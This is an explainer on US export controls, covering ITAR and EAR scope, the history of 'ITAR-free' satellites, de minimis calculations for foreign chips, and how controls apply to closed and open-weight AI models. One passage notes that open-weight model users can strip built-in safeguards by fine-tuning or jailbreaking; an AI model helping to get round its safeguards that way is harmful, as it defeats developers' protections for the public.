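# Avoiding US export controls with jurisdiction-free parts and open AI weights

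## How US export law attaches to a product, a model or a person

United States export controls are federal rules on what people may send or disclose to foreign countries and foreign nationals. They often still apply to American goods, parts and know-how long after these have left the country. If a control attaches to American content, what happens when people can do without that content?

Some foreign satellite makers responded by leaving out US parts and advertising the result as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the rules they wanted to avoid. Chip makers have since faced a similar choice, and in 2026 so have companies that buy artificial intelligence from American developers. Cremean (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, writes that governments want to control AI because it can strengthen the US military and economy, and because rivals can use American-made AI to strengthen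 theirs. Whether a control prevents rivals from doing so depends partly on what it attaches to.

### Two sets of rules

The State Department runs the stricter regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). It covers items on the US Munitions List, which includes weapons, military equipment, their parts, and related technical data and services. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to a State Department rule on govinfo, the government's publication site, the EAR covers anything that neither ITAR nor another agency's exclusive regime covers. This includes purely civilian goods, "dual-use" goods with both civil and military applications, and some purely military items that do not warrant ITAR treatment, according to the text that CustomsMobile reprints.

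Coming under the EAR is therefore normal, and it usually matters less than it sounds. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, distinguishes being "subject to the EAR" from needing a licence, which is official permission for a particular transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Under ITAR, by contrast, an exporter must get State Department approval before any export of a listed item unless a specific exemption applies, according to eCFR's *Subpart B—General Policies and Processes*. The department may also revoke, suspend or amend a licence without prior notice on foreign policy grounds, and the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts review most agency decisions, does not apply to it here. Foreign buyers therefore have to account for the risk that a licence will be changed or withdrawn.

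An export, in both regimes, is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. ITAR adds the "retransfer", a change of user or use within one foreign country, and the EAR have an equivalent. So a French company that buys a listed American part may need Washington's approval to send it on to Brazil, and also to hand it to another French company. (Launching a satellite into space is not an export under either regime. Shipping it to a foreign launch site is.)

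The list an item is on can matter more than what the item is. *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites* (2014), a note on the law firm Wiley's website, explains that most commercial communications satellites moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list on 10 November 2014. The move made the same satellites easier to export to many countries.

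### Five ways an item comes under US rules

A foreign maker's or buyer's product can come under US rules through any of five American connections. The examples here use the EAR.

1. The item is in the United States. A Japanese machine tool that changes ships in Los Angeles on its way to Chile is under the EAR while it is there.
2. The item is of US origin. An American-made chip stays under the EAR when a distributor in Singapore resells it to a factory in Vietnam.
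3. The item contains US parts. A computer assembled in Germany comes under the EAR if controlled American chips make up too much of its value (the usual thresholds are 10 and 25 percent, depending on the destination).
4. Someone made the item with US technology. A chip from a factory in Taiwan that runs on certain American-designed equipment can come under the EAR with nothing American inside it.
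5. Someone releases the item to a foreign person. An engineer in California who shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague on a work visa has, in law, exported it to India.

The last of these is a "deemed export". The source code was already under the EAR because it was in the United States, but the deemed export rule means that a conversation in an American office can count as a shipment abroad. A "foreign person" here is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the EAR and ITAR determine that person's country differently. The EAR use the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. ITAR, in the definitions that Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120* reproduces, counts every citizenship the person has ever held. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen is Canadian for the Commerce Department, and both Canadian and Iranian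 for the State Department.

The two regimes also treat American components in foreign products differently. Under the EAR, a maker can often get below the threshold by using fewer controlled parts. ITAR has no threshold, so a listed part remains controlled inside an unlisted product, however small its share. Trade lawyers call this the see-through rule. The State Department wrote in guidance that controls do not "disappear simply because the defense article is integrated into another item", as Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020) reported. One listed component can therefore require its maker's customers, and their customers, to seek American approval for the whole machine. This creates a much stronger incentive to remove the component altogether than to reduce the share of controlled parts.

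Removing parts may still not be enough, because the rules also cover people's work. ITAR treats help with the design, manufacture, testing or use of a listed item as a "defense service" that needs approval. After the 2014 reform, helping to fit a satellite to its launch rocket remained a defense service, even if the satellite had moved to the Commerce Department's list and no technical data changed hands. The EAR restrict certain activities of US persons anywhere in the world, mostly those connected with weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. A foreign maker that wants to avoid US jurisdiction entirely may therefore have to do without some American engineers.

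### Design-out, gaps and evasion

People use the word "avoidance" for three kinds of conduct that the law treats very differently.

Design-out means replacing controlled US parts so that US rules no longer apply to the product. It is lawful, and BIS tells readers of Part 734 that they have no obligations under the EAR if neither their item nor their activity is subject to the EAR. A company that redesigns a product to escape the rules does not breach Part 764, BIS's list of violations, which forbids any action taken "with intent to evade" them. A redesigned product with no American connection is not under the rules, so its maker has no provision to evade. But the redesign has to be real, because a product with one overlooked Munitions List part inside remains controlled, whatever its maker advertises.

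Exploiting a gap is different, because the American content is still there but the rules don't cover a way of using it. Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not import the most advanced American AI chips could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, because the chips stayed outside China and BIS treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) describes this as a significant gap in the controls. In a press release, BIS (2026) said a new rule was meant to stop companies from circumventing the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power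 to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

Evasion means hiding the fact that an item is under US rules and the transaction needs a licence. Someone might use a false label, make a false statement about the end user, or ship the item to a permitted country from which it travels on to a forbidden one (diversion). Evasion can be a crime or a civil violation, and willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Torres Trade Law's *EAR Enforcement Actions in 2021* describes a civil settlement with VTA Telecom, the California subsidiary of a Vietnamese state-owned telecommunications company. BIS charged VTA with six violations, including evasion and misrepresentation. VTA agreed to a penalty of $1,869,372 and had to employ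 a director of trade compliance.

The line between these categories moves when the government changes the rules. Renting chips remotely went from a gap in the rules to a licensing matter within a week. Designing out American parts can also stop working if Washington decides that using American manufacturing equipment brings a product under the EAR. The designer then has to find other equipment too.

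### Closed models, open weights and the AI stack

The product is harder to identify when it is an AI model. The core of a model is its weights, the numbers it acquires during training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture together are the entire functioning model. Handing over the weights is probably a release of technology under export-control law.

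The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs. A customer sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Whether that exchange is an export is contested, and the question became urgent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its models.

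*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download and adapt. Copies of the weights can end up on a university's machines in Nairobi, a bank's in São Paulo or a hobbyist's at home, and the developer cannot recall them. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that "developers lose control" once weights are published.

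Many people who use open-weight models never download them. They pay a hosting company, which holds a copy of the weights and answers their prompts much as a closed developer would. Bresnick and co-authors count at least 16 such companies outside China, including Amazon's cloud service, for the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Open weights can also come with commercial conditions. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, requires companies that serve its Kimi K3 model and pass $20 million in annual sales to negotiate with it.

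An AI service is built from layers, which the industry calls a stack: chips, data centres, model weights, and the software that connects them to the user. The layers can come from different countries. American companies design nearly all the AI chips now installed in data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the cloud market. China does not make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. A Brazilian firm that replaces an American model with a Chinese one may therefore end up running it on American chips in an American company's data centre. Bresnick and colleagues see a contradiction in US policy, since American success in infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. For export law, "free of US control" is a claim about a particular layer, and it can be true of the model even when the hardware is American.

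### The argument that controls undercut themselves

Critics of broad export controls often argue that the controls push people towards products that Washington cannot reach. Spelled out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. Controls raise the cost or the risk of relying on US products.
2. Substitutes exist.
3. Buyers switch to them.
4. Makers see the demand and invest in more and better substitutes.
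5. The controlling state loses sales, and loses sight of who uses the technology and for what.
6. Safety measures tied to the original products reach fewer users.

Most writers assert only part of this. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (July 2026) reported that limits on access to the most advanced American models were accelerating companies' interest in open-source alternatives, which is weaker evidence than cancelled contracts would be. Tech Policy Press's *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* goes further, predicting "jurisdictional arbitrage" (moving an activity to wherever the rules are laxest), allies who start building their own AI, and less visibility into where models go. An article in Just Security considers a different restriction and argues that if Washington shut down American open-weight development, the spread of open AI would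 shift towards Chinese models. In that case users would lose an open American product, so a finding about closed models would not settle whether the argument is right.

The steps can fail independently. A buyer who resents a licence requirement may find nothing comparable to buy. Makers of substitutes may have been investing anyway. Beijing already wants China to be the leading provider of transformative AI, especially in the Global South, so a better Chinese model is weak evidence that American controls prompted the investment. American firms may also lose only some of the sales, since a customer who moves to a Chinese model on an American cloud still pays for American chips and hosting.

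The location of the weights matters most for safety. The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, close an account or change the model for everyone at once. Özcan and colleagues point out that users of an open-weight model can get past its built-in safeguards by training it further ("fine-tuning") or by writing prompts designed to defeat them ("jailbreaking"). Jailbreaks can also work on closed models, but there the developer can respond. A company that hosts an open model can still turn a customer away, but no outside company can do so if the customer runs the model on its own machines.

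## Satellites built without US parts, 1999 to 2014

In the early 2000s a French company began selling communications satellites advertised as free of ITAR parts, so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. US officials surveyed the American space industry twice to find out what the rules were costing it. In 2013 the company conceded that its satellites had contained ITAR parts. The episode lasted long enough, and produced enough data, to test several steps of the argument that export controls defeat their own purpose.

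### How satellites came back under ITAR

From 1976 the State Department generally controlled commercial satellites as munitions, and presidents loosened the controls in steps. In 1988 Ronald Reagan agreed to let Chinese rockets launch nine American satellites over six years. After the Chinese government attacked demonstrators in Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress banned exports of US satellites for launch in China unless the president waived the ban, and presidents used the waiver at least seven times. George H. W. Bush moved control of the less advanced communications satellites to the Commerce Department in 1992, and Bill Clinton moved control of the rest in March 1996. Mahon (2008), in *The International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, a paper for the US Army War College, points out that the State Department kept control of the know-how for building the satellites.

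By then two Chinese launches carrying American-built satellites had failed. The first, in 1995, destroyed a Hughes satellite, and the second, in February 1996, destroyed Intelsat 708, built by Space Systems/Loral. An insurance broker would not arrange cover for more launches until it knew the cause, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee with engineers from Loral, Hughes, Intelsat and Daimler-Benz. No US official took part, according to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The committee doubted the Chinese explanation and suggested two other places where the rocket might have failed.

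The Defense Department concluded that the committee had very likely led the Chinese to the real fault. Critics feared that the same knowledge would help China's ballistic missiles. Legally, the advice was a defense service, which the companies had no licence to provide because their Commerce licence covered the satellite but not the rocket. Mahon adds that Commerce had approved the disclosure, but the State Department disputed its authority to do so. Three companies, including Boeing, which had since bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $65 million in fines.

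Several members of Congress blamed the looser controls. In 1998 Congress passed a defence authorisation act that put commercial satellites and all related equipment back on the Munitions List from 15 March 1999. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) attributes this change to the Cox Report, a House committee's account of technology transfers to China. But the report came out in 1999, after the law had passed, so the committee's investigation, not its report, prompted Congress to act.

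### Why a single American part was enough

The change affected far more than American-made satellites. Issue Number One, a news site from the City University of New York's journalism school, reported that the State Department classified every satellite part as a munition, including screws, bolts and brackets.

If a builder in Cannes fits one such bolt to a satellite, the bolt stays on the Munitions List under the see-through rule. Taking the satellite to a Chinese launch site then counts as reexporting the bolt to China, which ITAR prohibits because of the US arms embargo. The ban applies even if the bolt costs a few dollars or the satellite will soon leave China for orbit.

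A builder that wanted Chinese launches could therefore either use no American parts or limit its American parts to those that fell outside ITAR, as ordinary commercial or dual-use goods under the EAR. Either satellite would be "ITAR-free", but the second only if every American part in it had been classified correctly.

Alcatel Space, a French satellite builder, began to market an ITAR-free satellite in 2002, by Hoffner's account, and first launched one on a Chinese rocket on 12 April 2005. The company's name changes in the sources because of two mergers. In 2005 Alcatel and the Italian group Finmeccanica combined their space businesses as Alcatel Alenia Space. Thales took over Alcatel's share in 2007, and the company became Thales Alenia Space. (Hoffner puts the Thales purchase in 2005, which is the year of the earlier merger.)

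China was the main market. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a January 2006 essay in The Space Review, reports that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to US export rules since the 1999 change. Chinese operators had placed more than six orders with European and Israeli builders, at an estimated loss of $1.5 to $3 billion to the US economy. Some customers elsewhere also wanted the option to launch on Chinese rockets. Eutelsat, a satellite operator in Paris, ordered two satellites without American components from Thales Alenia Space, which left it free to launch on a Chinese Long March rocket, the trade magazine Via Satellite reported in 2011.

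Some operators avoided American builders without trying to avoid American parts. The Space Review lists Arabsat, Telesat Canada and Intelsat among those that chose Europe's other large builder, Astrium, because they feared American licensing delays. Astrium did not try to be ITAR-free. Colin Paynter, its head of strategy, told Via Satellite that ITAR-free products were a niche, that some components were best bought in the United States, and that avoiding them would mean "a trade-off in quality". He said Astrium had sold many satellites without any trouble from ITAR. The three operators probably got satellites with US-controlled parts inside, but they avoided dealing with an American company that needed Washington's approval to discuss technical details with them.

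Some components were also redesigned to avoid US parts. According to a report relayed by the Air Force Research Laboratory, the European Space Agency spent a year studying the effects of ITAR, after which a star tracker (a sensor that determines a spacecraft's orientation from the stars) was redesigned to be "ITAR-free", with French parts replacing American ones. American companies complained that the agency was telling European firms to find non-US suppliers and paying to develop competing products.

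### The controlled parts in the ITAR-free satellite

Thales Alenia Space gave up its ITAR-free line in 2013 and at first blamed the US government. Its officials said that the State Department was trying to bring every satellite nut and bolt under ITAR, and that ordinary components had been added to the Munitions List to stop the company from selling to China. European Space Agency officials agreed.

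On 9 August the company changed its account. In a statement that SpaceNews printed in full, it said it would no longer call certain versions of its Spacebus 4000 satellite "unrestricted". It said that from about 2000 some American component makers had classified their hardware as commercial or dual-use when it was subject to ITAR. The State Department had concluded that the American suppliers were responsible for any violations and that Thales had an effective compliance programme.

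On the same day, the State Department announced a settlement with Aeroflex, an electronics company in Plainview, New York, as Export Law Blog's *Voluntary Disclosure to DDTC Leads to $8 Million Fine* (2013) reported. (DDTC is the State Department office that runs ITAR.) Hoffner names Aeroflex among the American suppliers to Thales. According to the department's announcement, carried by Scoop as *State Department Concludes Settlement of Export Violations*, Aeroflex did not properly determine which export control regime covered its parts from 1999 to 2009. The company voluntarily disclosed hundreds of violations. Some were its own unauthorised exports, and others were exports of controlled microelectronics by American customers who had relied on its classification.

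Aeroflex agreed to a penalty of $8 million, half of it suspended to cover spending on compliance. It had also asked for an official ruling on some parts bound for Indian satellites, and SpaceNews says it shipped them before the review ended. Such a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination, is the government's only way to settle whether an item is on the Munitions List, according to the State Department's charging letter, quoted in ICPA's *The DDTC-Aeroflex Inc. Settlement* (2013).

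It is hard to know how far to believe the second account over the first. The August statement suited both sides, because it cleared Thales and implied that the State Department had never changed which parts it controlled. But BIS acknowledged in its *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) that both regimes relied on largely undefined catch-all provisions, under which companies struggled to classify their products consistently. A supplier could misread such a provision in good faith for years, and the correction would look like a new rule to a buyer such as Thales.

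The Thales case shows how difficult it is to prove that a product contains nothing controlled. Thales made its American suppliers certify which regime each part fell under, and the State Department found nothing wrong with that procedure. Thales's claim was still false for more than a decade. Invoices can show where a part was made, but its legal classification is a judgement that an agency can overturn after the satellite is in orbit. A maker that uses no American parts has much less to prove, though in Paynter's view the quality suffers.

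### What the rules cost American makers

The Air Force Research Laboratory led the first large study. BIS ran its survey, sending a questionnaire in early 2007 to 274 space companies and business units. The law required them to answer, and 202 did. They reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of ITAR licensing, or about $588 million a year. This was about 1 percent of the industry's revenue, but most of the industry's customers were American, and Hoffner calculates that the loss equalled 17 percent of its foreign sales.

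Refusals explain little of the move away from US parts, since the State Department denied only about 1 percent of applications. A company needed a technical assistance agreement before it could hold technical discussions with a foreign customer, and the time to approve one roughly doubled, from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. Sixteen percent of the companies had decided not to apply for licences in future. Over a third said that ITAR-free products had affected them, and some reported that foreign governments asked for them in tenders.

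The companies made these estimates themselves, and companies that want looser rules have a reason to estimate high. They also had to guess why foreign customers went elsewhere, and the surveyors didn't ask those customers.

BIS collected the second survey in 2012 and 2013 and received 3,780 replies, 995 of them from organisations that used the export control system for space products. These exporters estimated that they lost between $988 million and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012, or about $250 million to $500 million a year. This annual estimate was lower than in the first survey, although satellites were still under ITAR and far more organisations had answered. The comparison is rough because the second survey asked for ranges rather than amounts. Two organisations reported losses above $100 million each, but most of those that reported any loss put it below $2 million.

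In the same survey, 223 respondents said US rules had encouraged foreign organisations to offer ITAR-free products, and 257 said the rules had encouraged foreign organisations to design out or avoid buying American parts. The 223 were 6 percent of all respondents, but about a fifth of exporters gave this answer. BIS gave respondents a list of eight harms to choose from but no equivalent list of benefits, so the totals show how widely the industry shared a complaint but not how large the problem was.

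The written comments show that American companies were also designing out American parts. One very large company with a foreign parent had developed a non-US circuit to keep ITAR out of its French product. Another had set up research facilities abroad to evaluate ITAR-free products of its own. Other respondents lost business because they misunderstood the rules. A large company turned down a Canadian order for magnets that the customer said were not controlled, because it found the rules hard to decipher. Of the respondents who said they avoided exports under the EAR, 27 wrote about ITAR in their explanations.

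Market share ought to be a firmer measure than opinion, but the published figures disagree widely.

| What was counted | US share before | US share after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue, including government satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
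| The same, geosynchronous satellites only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (by January 2006) | The Space Review |
| Satellite sales | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) | Aerospace Industries Association, in Issue Number One |

Much of the difference comes from the late 1990s, when American companies built large fleets of small satellites for Iridium and Globalstar. Counting every satellite launched gives a very high starting share. Counting only geosynchronous satellites, the large and expensive ones that stay above one point on the equator, gives a fall of ten points. Including government satellites lowers the starting share to 63 percent. The trade association's fall of fifty points is the least reliable of the five estimates because it compares only two years in a market that swings from year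 to year. The same association said that the regulations cost its members $20.8 billion a year. That figure must cover more than satellites, because satellite makers worldwide took in $12 billion in 2006.

The Space Review also reports that Alcatel doubled its share from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, and Mahon repeats this as evidence that the ITAR-free product was a wise business move. The dates don't fit that explanation well, because the industry books a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, and the first launch of an Alcatel satellite on a Chinese rocket came in 2005. The ITAR-free satellites sold for Chinese launch therefore contributed nothing to the doubling if the share was measured by revenue, though they may have contributed if it was measured by orders.

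### Hoffner's five objections

Hoffner accepts that ITAR licensing cost companies money, but he gives five reasons to doubt that ITAR-free satellites were driving the United States out of the market.

Hoffner begins with the years after 2008, which most of the studies don't cover. The US share had begun to recover by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, the highest ever, while satellites were still under ITAR. The recovery is strong evidence against a 2011 claim by William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at Commerce, who told Via Satellite that the lost market share was "permanently lost". It is weaker evidence that foreign customers returned. Hoffner's share is based on industry revenue figures that include government satellites, so a few expensive American military satellites launched in the same year could raise it without any foreign buyer coming back. Hoffner also concedes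 that the share might have been even higher without ITAR. The US may therefore have been steadily losing foreign orders while its total share looked healthy.

The second objection is that the baseline, the 63 percent US share of revenue in 1996 to 1998, came largely from satellites that customers had ordered in the early 1990s, under ITAR. Commercial satellites had been outside ITAR for only three years before 1999, and revenue appears years after an order. The objection is slightly too strong, because Commerce had been handling some satellites since 1992, but it does undermine a simple comparison of a Commerce period with a State period. The delay between order and revenue also causes a problem that Hoffner doesn't mention. According to the yearly revenues in the Air Force Research Laboratory's study, the US share was already about 40 percent in 2001, and it was 42 percent for 2002 to 2006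 as a whole. Customers had ordered most of the satellites launched in 2001 two or three years earlier, either before the law took effect or just afterwards. So most of the fall in revenue share seems to have come too early for the 1999 law to have caused it, although licensing delays could have held up some launches. The companies' own reports of lost contracts don't depend on the baseline.

Hoffner's third point is that the dot-com bubble burst in the same years, Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled a large planned fleet. A worldwide slump would not by itself change one country's share, but American builders had depended more than others on these fleets. The geosynchronous figures exclude them and still fall from 72 to 62 percent. The slump can explain much of the fall in the broader figures, but probably not all of the ten-point fall in the geosynchronous share.

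Fourth, by 2014 almost nobody was selling ITAR-free satellites, and the best-selling satellite marketed as ITAR-free had never been so. This is Hoffner's strongest evidence that the product was small and fragile, but it is weaker evidence about demand. Customers bought Thales's line for years, and Thales gave it up after a State Department investigation because the regulator had made it impossible to sell, not because it had failed in the market. Redesigned components, such as the star tracker, could also remain in use whether or not anyone sold a complete ITAR-free satellite.

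Hoffner's last objection is that rivals would have grown anyway. China launched a test satellite for its own navigation system in 2000, and Europe was developing Galileo, both for reasons of national security and employment that had little to do with export rules. When BIS asked American companies in 2007 what made foreign products competitive, their most common write-in answer was "Buy European" or protectionism. France guaranteed loans for satellite exports, and European governments invested directly in commercial satellite designs. But he admits that one can easily argue that the stricter rules sped the process up, and the European Space Agency's study of ITAR suggests that they influenced which parts Europeans chose to replace. One can reasonably blame ITAR for this effect on the direction of investment, more than for the growth of foreign industry in general.

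### The 2014 reform and the exception for China

By the time Hoffner's evidence was available, US officials had already acted on the complaint. The Obama administration began reviewing export controls in August 2009. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that European makers were advertising their satellites as outside US controls and drawing away customers, scientists and engineers. Congress had put satellites on the Munitions List by law, so the president needed its permission to take them off, which he got in the defence authorisation act for 2013.

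The Defense Department then went through the satellite category item by item. An item stayed under ITAR if it was inherently military, or if it gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and was almost exclusively available from American sources. Evidence that Europeans were making substitutes therefore became relevant to the decision. Sixteen specific technologies stayed under ITAR, including certain high-performance star trackers and atomic clocks. Commercial communications satellites, less capable imaging satellites, radiation-hardened electronics and hundreds of thousands of particular parts moved to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction in November 2014.

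The items went into new categories known in the trade as 9x515. The 9 stands for spacecraft and propulsion on the Commerce list, and the x stands for a letter that separates hardware (9A515) from test equipment, software and technology. The 5 marks a series for former munitions, and the 15 refers to Category XV, the part of the Munitions List that used to cover satellites. The change made exporting cheaper and simpler. Commerce charges nothing for a licence application, its licences last four years by default, and it doesn't ask for a purchase order first. Exporters could often ship to many close allies without an individual licence, under an exception open to 13 of the industry's 20 leading foreign destinations.

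None of this applied to China. Congress required a policy of denial for 9x515 exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary of commerce who oversaw the change, explained in 2016 that Congress had insisted on keeping the full embargo, so no American content of this kind could go to China, however insignificant, even inside a foreign product. The see-through rule therefore continued for China under another name, in place of the percentage threshold that the EAR usually apply to foreign-made goods.

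The reform gave operators in Canada or Italy that had avoided American parts because of delay less reason to do so, but an operator that wanted a Chinese launch faced the same bar as in 2002 and had the same reason to look for a satellite without American parts. Hoffner thinks this exclusion, together with shrinking defence budgets and a growing commercial market, made the reform politically possible, and that ITAR-free satellites served mostly as a rallying cry.

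Later changes followed the same pattern. Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* (2024), a law firm's summary of rules from October 2024, reports that the US removed licence requirements for certain spacecraft parts going to more than thirty allied countries. A proposed exception for commercial space activities excluded Country Group D:5, the embargoed countries that include China.

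Thales Alenia Space continued to buy American components. De Selding's *Thales Alenia Space* reports that, at a conference in Colorado Springs on 15 April 2026, the company called US export rules a risk factor in buying them, but one it had learned to deal with. The company said it spends more than $100 million a year in the United States and sees no near-term reduction in its US content.

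## How much US content brings a foreign chip under US rules

The satellite builders who wanted Chinese launches had to remove every controlled American part. The Commerce Department is usually less strict. Under its de minimis rule, US controls cover most foreign goods only if their controlled American content exceeds a set percentage. Staying under that percentage is no longer enough to exempt advanced chips, because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has added rules based on the tools and software used to produce them, which a maker can't avoid by changing parts.

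### The percentage test

The test is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which is Part 734 of the EAR, and a supplement explains the arithmetic. The supplement dates from 2008, when BIS revised the test in *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008). The seller does the calculation and must keep a record of the method. It has five steps:

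1. List the US-origin items inside the product and find each one's classification under the EAR. An item counts as inside only if the product needs it to work, sellers customarily include it, and it travels with the product.
2. Keep only the items that would need a licence if someone shipped them separately to the product's destination.
3. Add up their fair market value in the country where the maker builds the product. This is usually what the maker paid for them.
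4. Divide that sum by the fair market value of the finished product in the country where the maker sells it, and multiply by 100.
5. Compare the result with the threshold for the destination, which is 10 or 25 percent.

A foreign product with US content at or below the threshold is not subject to the EAR. The threshold is 10 percent for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, the EAR's lists of countries that the US government treats as supporters of terrorism or keeps under a unilateral embargo, such as North Korea and Cuba. It is 25 percent for all other countries, including China, though several products have no minimum threshold if they are going to China.

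US content counts towards a product's US share only if it would need a licence for the destination country, so the same product can have a different share for each country. Part 744 of the EAR, which contains the restrictions on particular customers and uses, doesn't affect the count. A part therefore doesn't count if it would need a licence only because the buyer is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Parts that qualify for licence exception GBS don't count either. Parts that need any other exception do count, according to a BIS guide, *De minimis Rules Guidelines*.

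The rules limit how far a maker can lower the US share through accounting. A subsidiary that buys parts cheaply from its American parent must value them at the price an unrelated customer would pay, and makers may not depreciate the values. But the share is the purchase price of the US parts divided by the selling price of the product, so the maker's labour, profit and foreign parts all lower it.

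Software and technology have extra conditions. A maker can count US software as part of a machine only if the software is lightly controlled, and other software has to pass its own test. Anyone who mixes controlled US technology (know-how such as drawings or process instructions) into foreign technology must send BIS a report on the calculation, and may rely on the result if BIS hasn't responded within 30 days.

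### One server, two destinations

Suppose a South Korean company sells a server for $100,000. It contains $18,000 of American chips that would need a licence to either Kenya or Cuba. The server is an ordinary business machine, well below the performance at which the special rules for fast computers and AI chips begin. Its US share is:

18,000 ÷ 100,000 × 100 = 18 percent

For Kenya, 18 percent is below the 25 percent threshold, so the server is not subject to the EAR and the company can ship it without asking BIS. For Cuba, 18 percent is above the 10 percent threshold, so the server is subject to the EAR and the company must check whether it needs a licence. If a buyer in Kenya later wants to send the server on to Cuba, the 10 percent threshold applies to that shipment.

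For North Korea the share could be higher still. Suppose the server also contains $5,000 of ordinary American parts, such as fans and cables. These need no licence for Kenya, so they don't count there. Under the BIS guide, even uncontrolled goods like these count when the destination is North Korea, which would bring the share to 23 percent.

The test also doesn't override other American law. If the South Korean company belongs to an American parent, Treasury Department sanctions may forbid a sale that the de minimis rule would allow.

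### Redesigning from 30 percent to 24

Suppose the company also makes a $100,000 machine with $30,000 of controlled American chips, and replaces $6,000 of them with Japanese ones. The controlled American share falls from 30 to 24 percent, so the machine is no longer subject to the EAR when sent to Kenya. The company no longer needs a BIS licence to send it there, even to a customer on the Entity List, because that list restricts only items subject to the EAR.

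It could get the same result without removing any American chips by adding enough foreign memory to make the machine worth $120,000. The $30,000 of American chips would then be exactly 25 percent of the machine's value, which is low enough.

Several things stay the same after the redesign:

- Cuba is still out of reach without a licence, because the controlled content would have to fall to $10,000.
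- The remaining American chips are still subject to the EAR as chips. The company needs whatever licence applies when it buys them, and again if it sends some to Kenya as spare parts.
- The result depends on prices. If competition forces the company to cut the machine's price to $95,000, the share rises to 25.3 percent and the machine is back under the EAR.
- The company may have designed the machine with American software. This never counted towards the 30 percent, so removing it would not have lowered the figure.

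The redesign therefore works only for particular destinations at particular prices. It leaves the maker in a much weaker position than using no American parts would, but it costs much less.

### Products with no threshold

For some products BIS has set the threshold at zero, so any amount of the specified American content brings them under US rules. These products include encryption technology, some technology for gas turbine engines, and fast computers that contain certain American chips and are going to listed sensitive countries. The ban on controlled US satellite content reaching China also has no minimum amount.

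The newest rules cover chipmaking tools. A foreign-made tool on a specified list comes under the EAR, however small its share of US content, if it contains a controlled US-origin chip and is going to Macau or to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A tool that costs tens of millions of dollars can therefore come under the EAR because of a five-dollar American chip. BIS applies a similar zero threshold to other chipmaking equipment for certain Chinese factories and listed companies.

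A tool maker can still avoid these rules by using a chip from somewhere else. The see-through rule had the same weakness with satellites.

### From parts to tools

The percentage test counts only what is in the product itself. It leaves out the machines that made the product, and the supplement excludes the technology and source code used to design or produce it. A chip from a Taiwanese factory can have a US share of zero even if its designer used American software and the factory used American machines.

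Advanced foreign chips usually contain almost nothing American, but they are designed and made with American software and machines. Companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines that nearly every advanced factory uses, and Synopsys and Cadence supply much of the design software. A chip company that wanted to avoid US rules by redesigning its product would therefore have had little US content to remove.

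The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to such products. A foreign-made item can meet its test by either of two routes:

- The item is the direct product of specified US technology or software. This covers a chip that someone designed with controlled American software.
- The item comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of such technology or software, or from a plant with a "major component" that is. Part 734 defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential American machine in a factory can therefore be enough.

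Buying the machine from an American company's plant in Malaysia, or from a Japanese firm that built it with the specified US technology, doesn't avoid the rule. In most versions, it doesn't matter where the machine was built.

Each version of the rule adds a second condition about the type of product, its destination, the customer or the use. Without it, most of the world's chips would be under US jurisdiction. A chip for a washing machine in Turkey normally doesn't meet the second condition of any version, so US rules don't apply to it, even if it comes from the same factory as a chip that they do cover.

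### From Huawei to chipmaking tools

The general direct product rule is much older than the dispute over chips. It covers foreign goods that are subject to national security controls and come from US technology that required a written assurance from the recipient. BIS began to use direct product rules far more widely because of one company.

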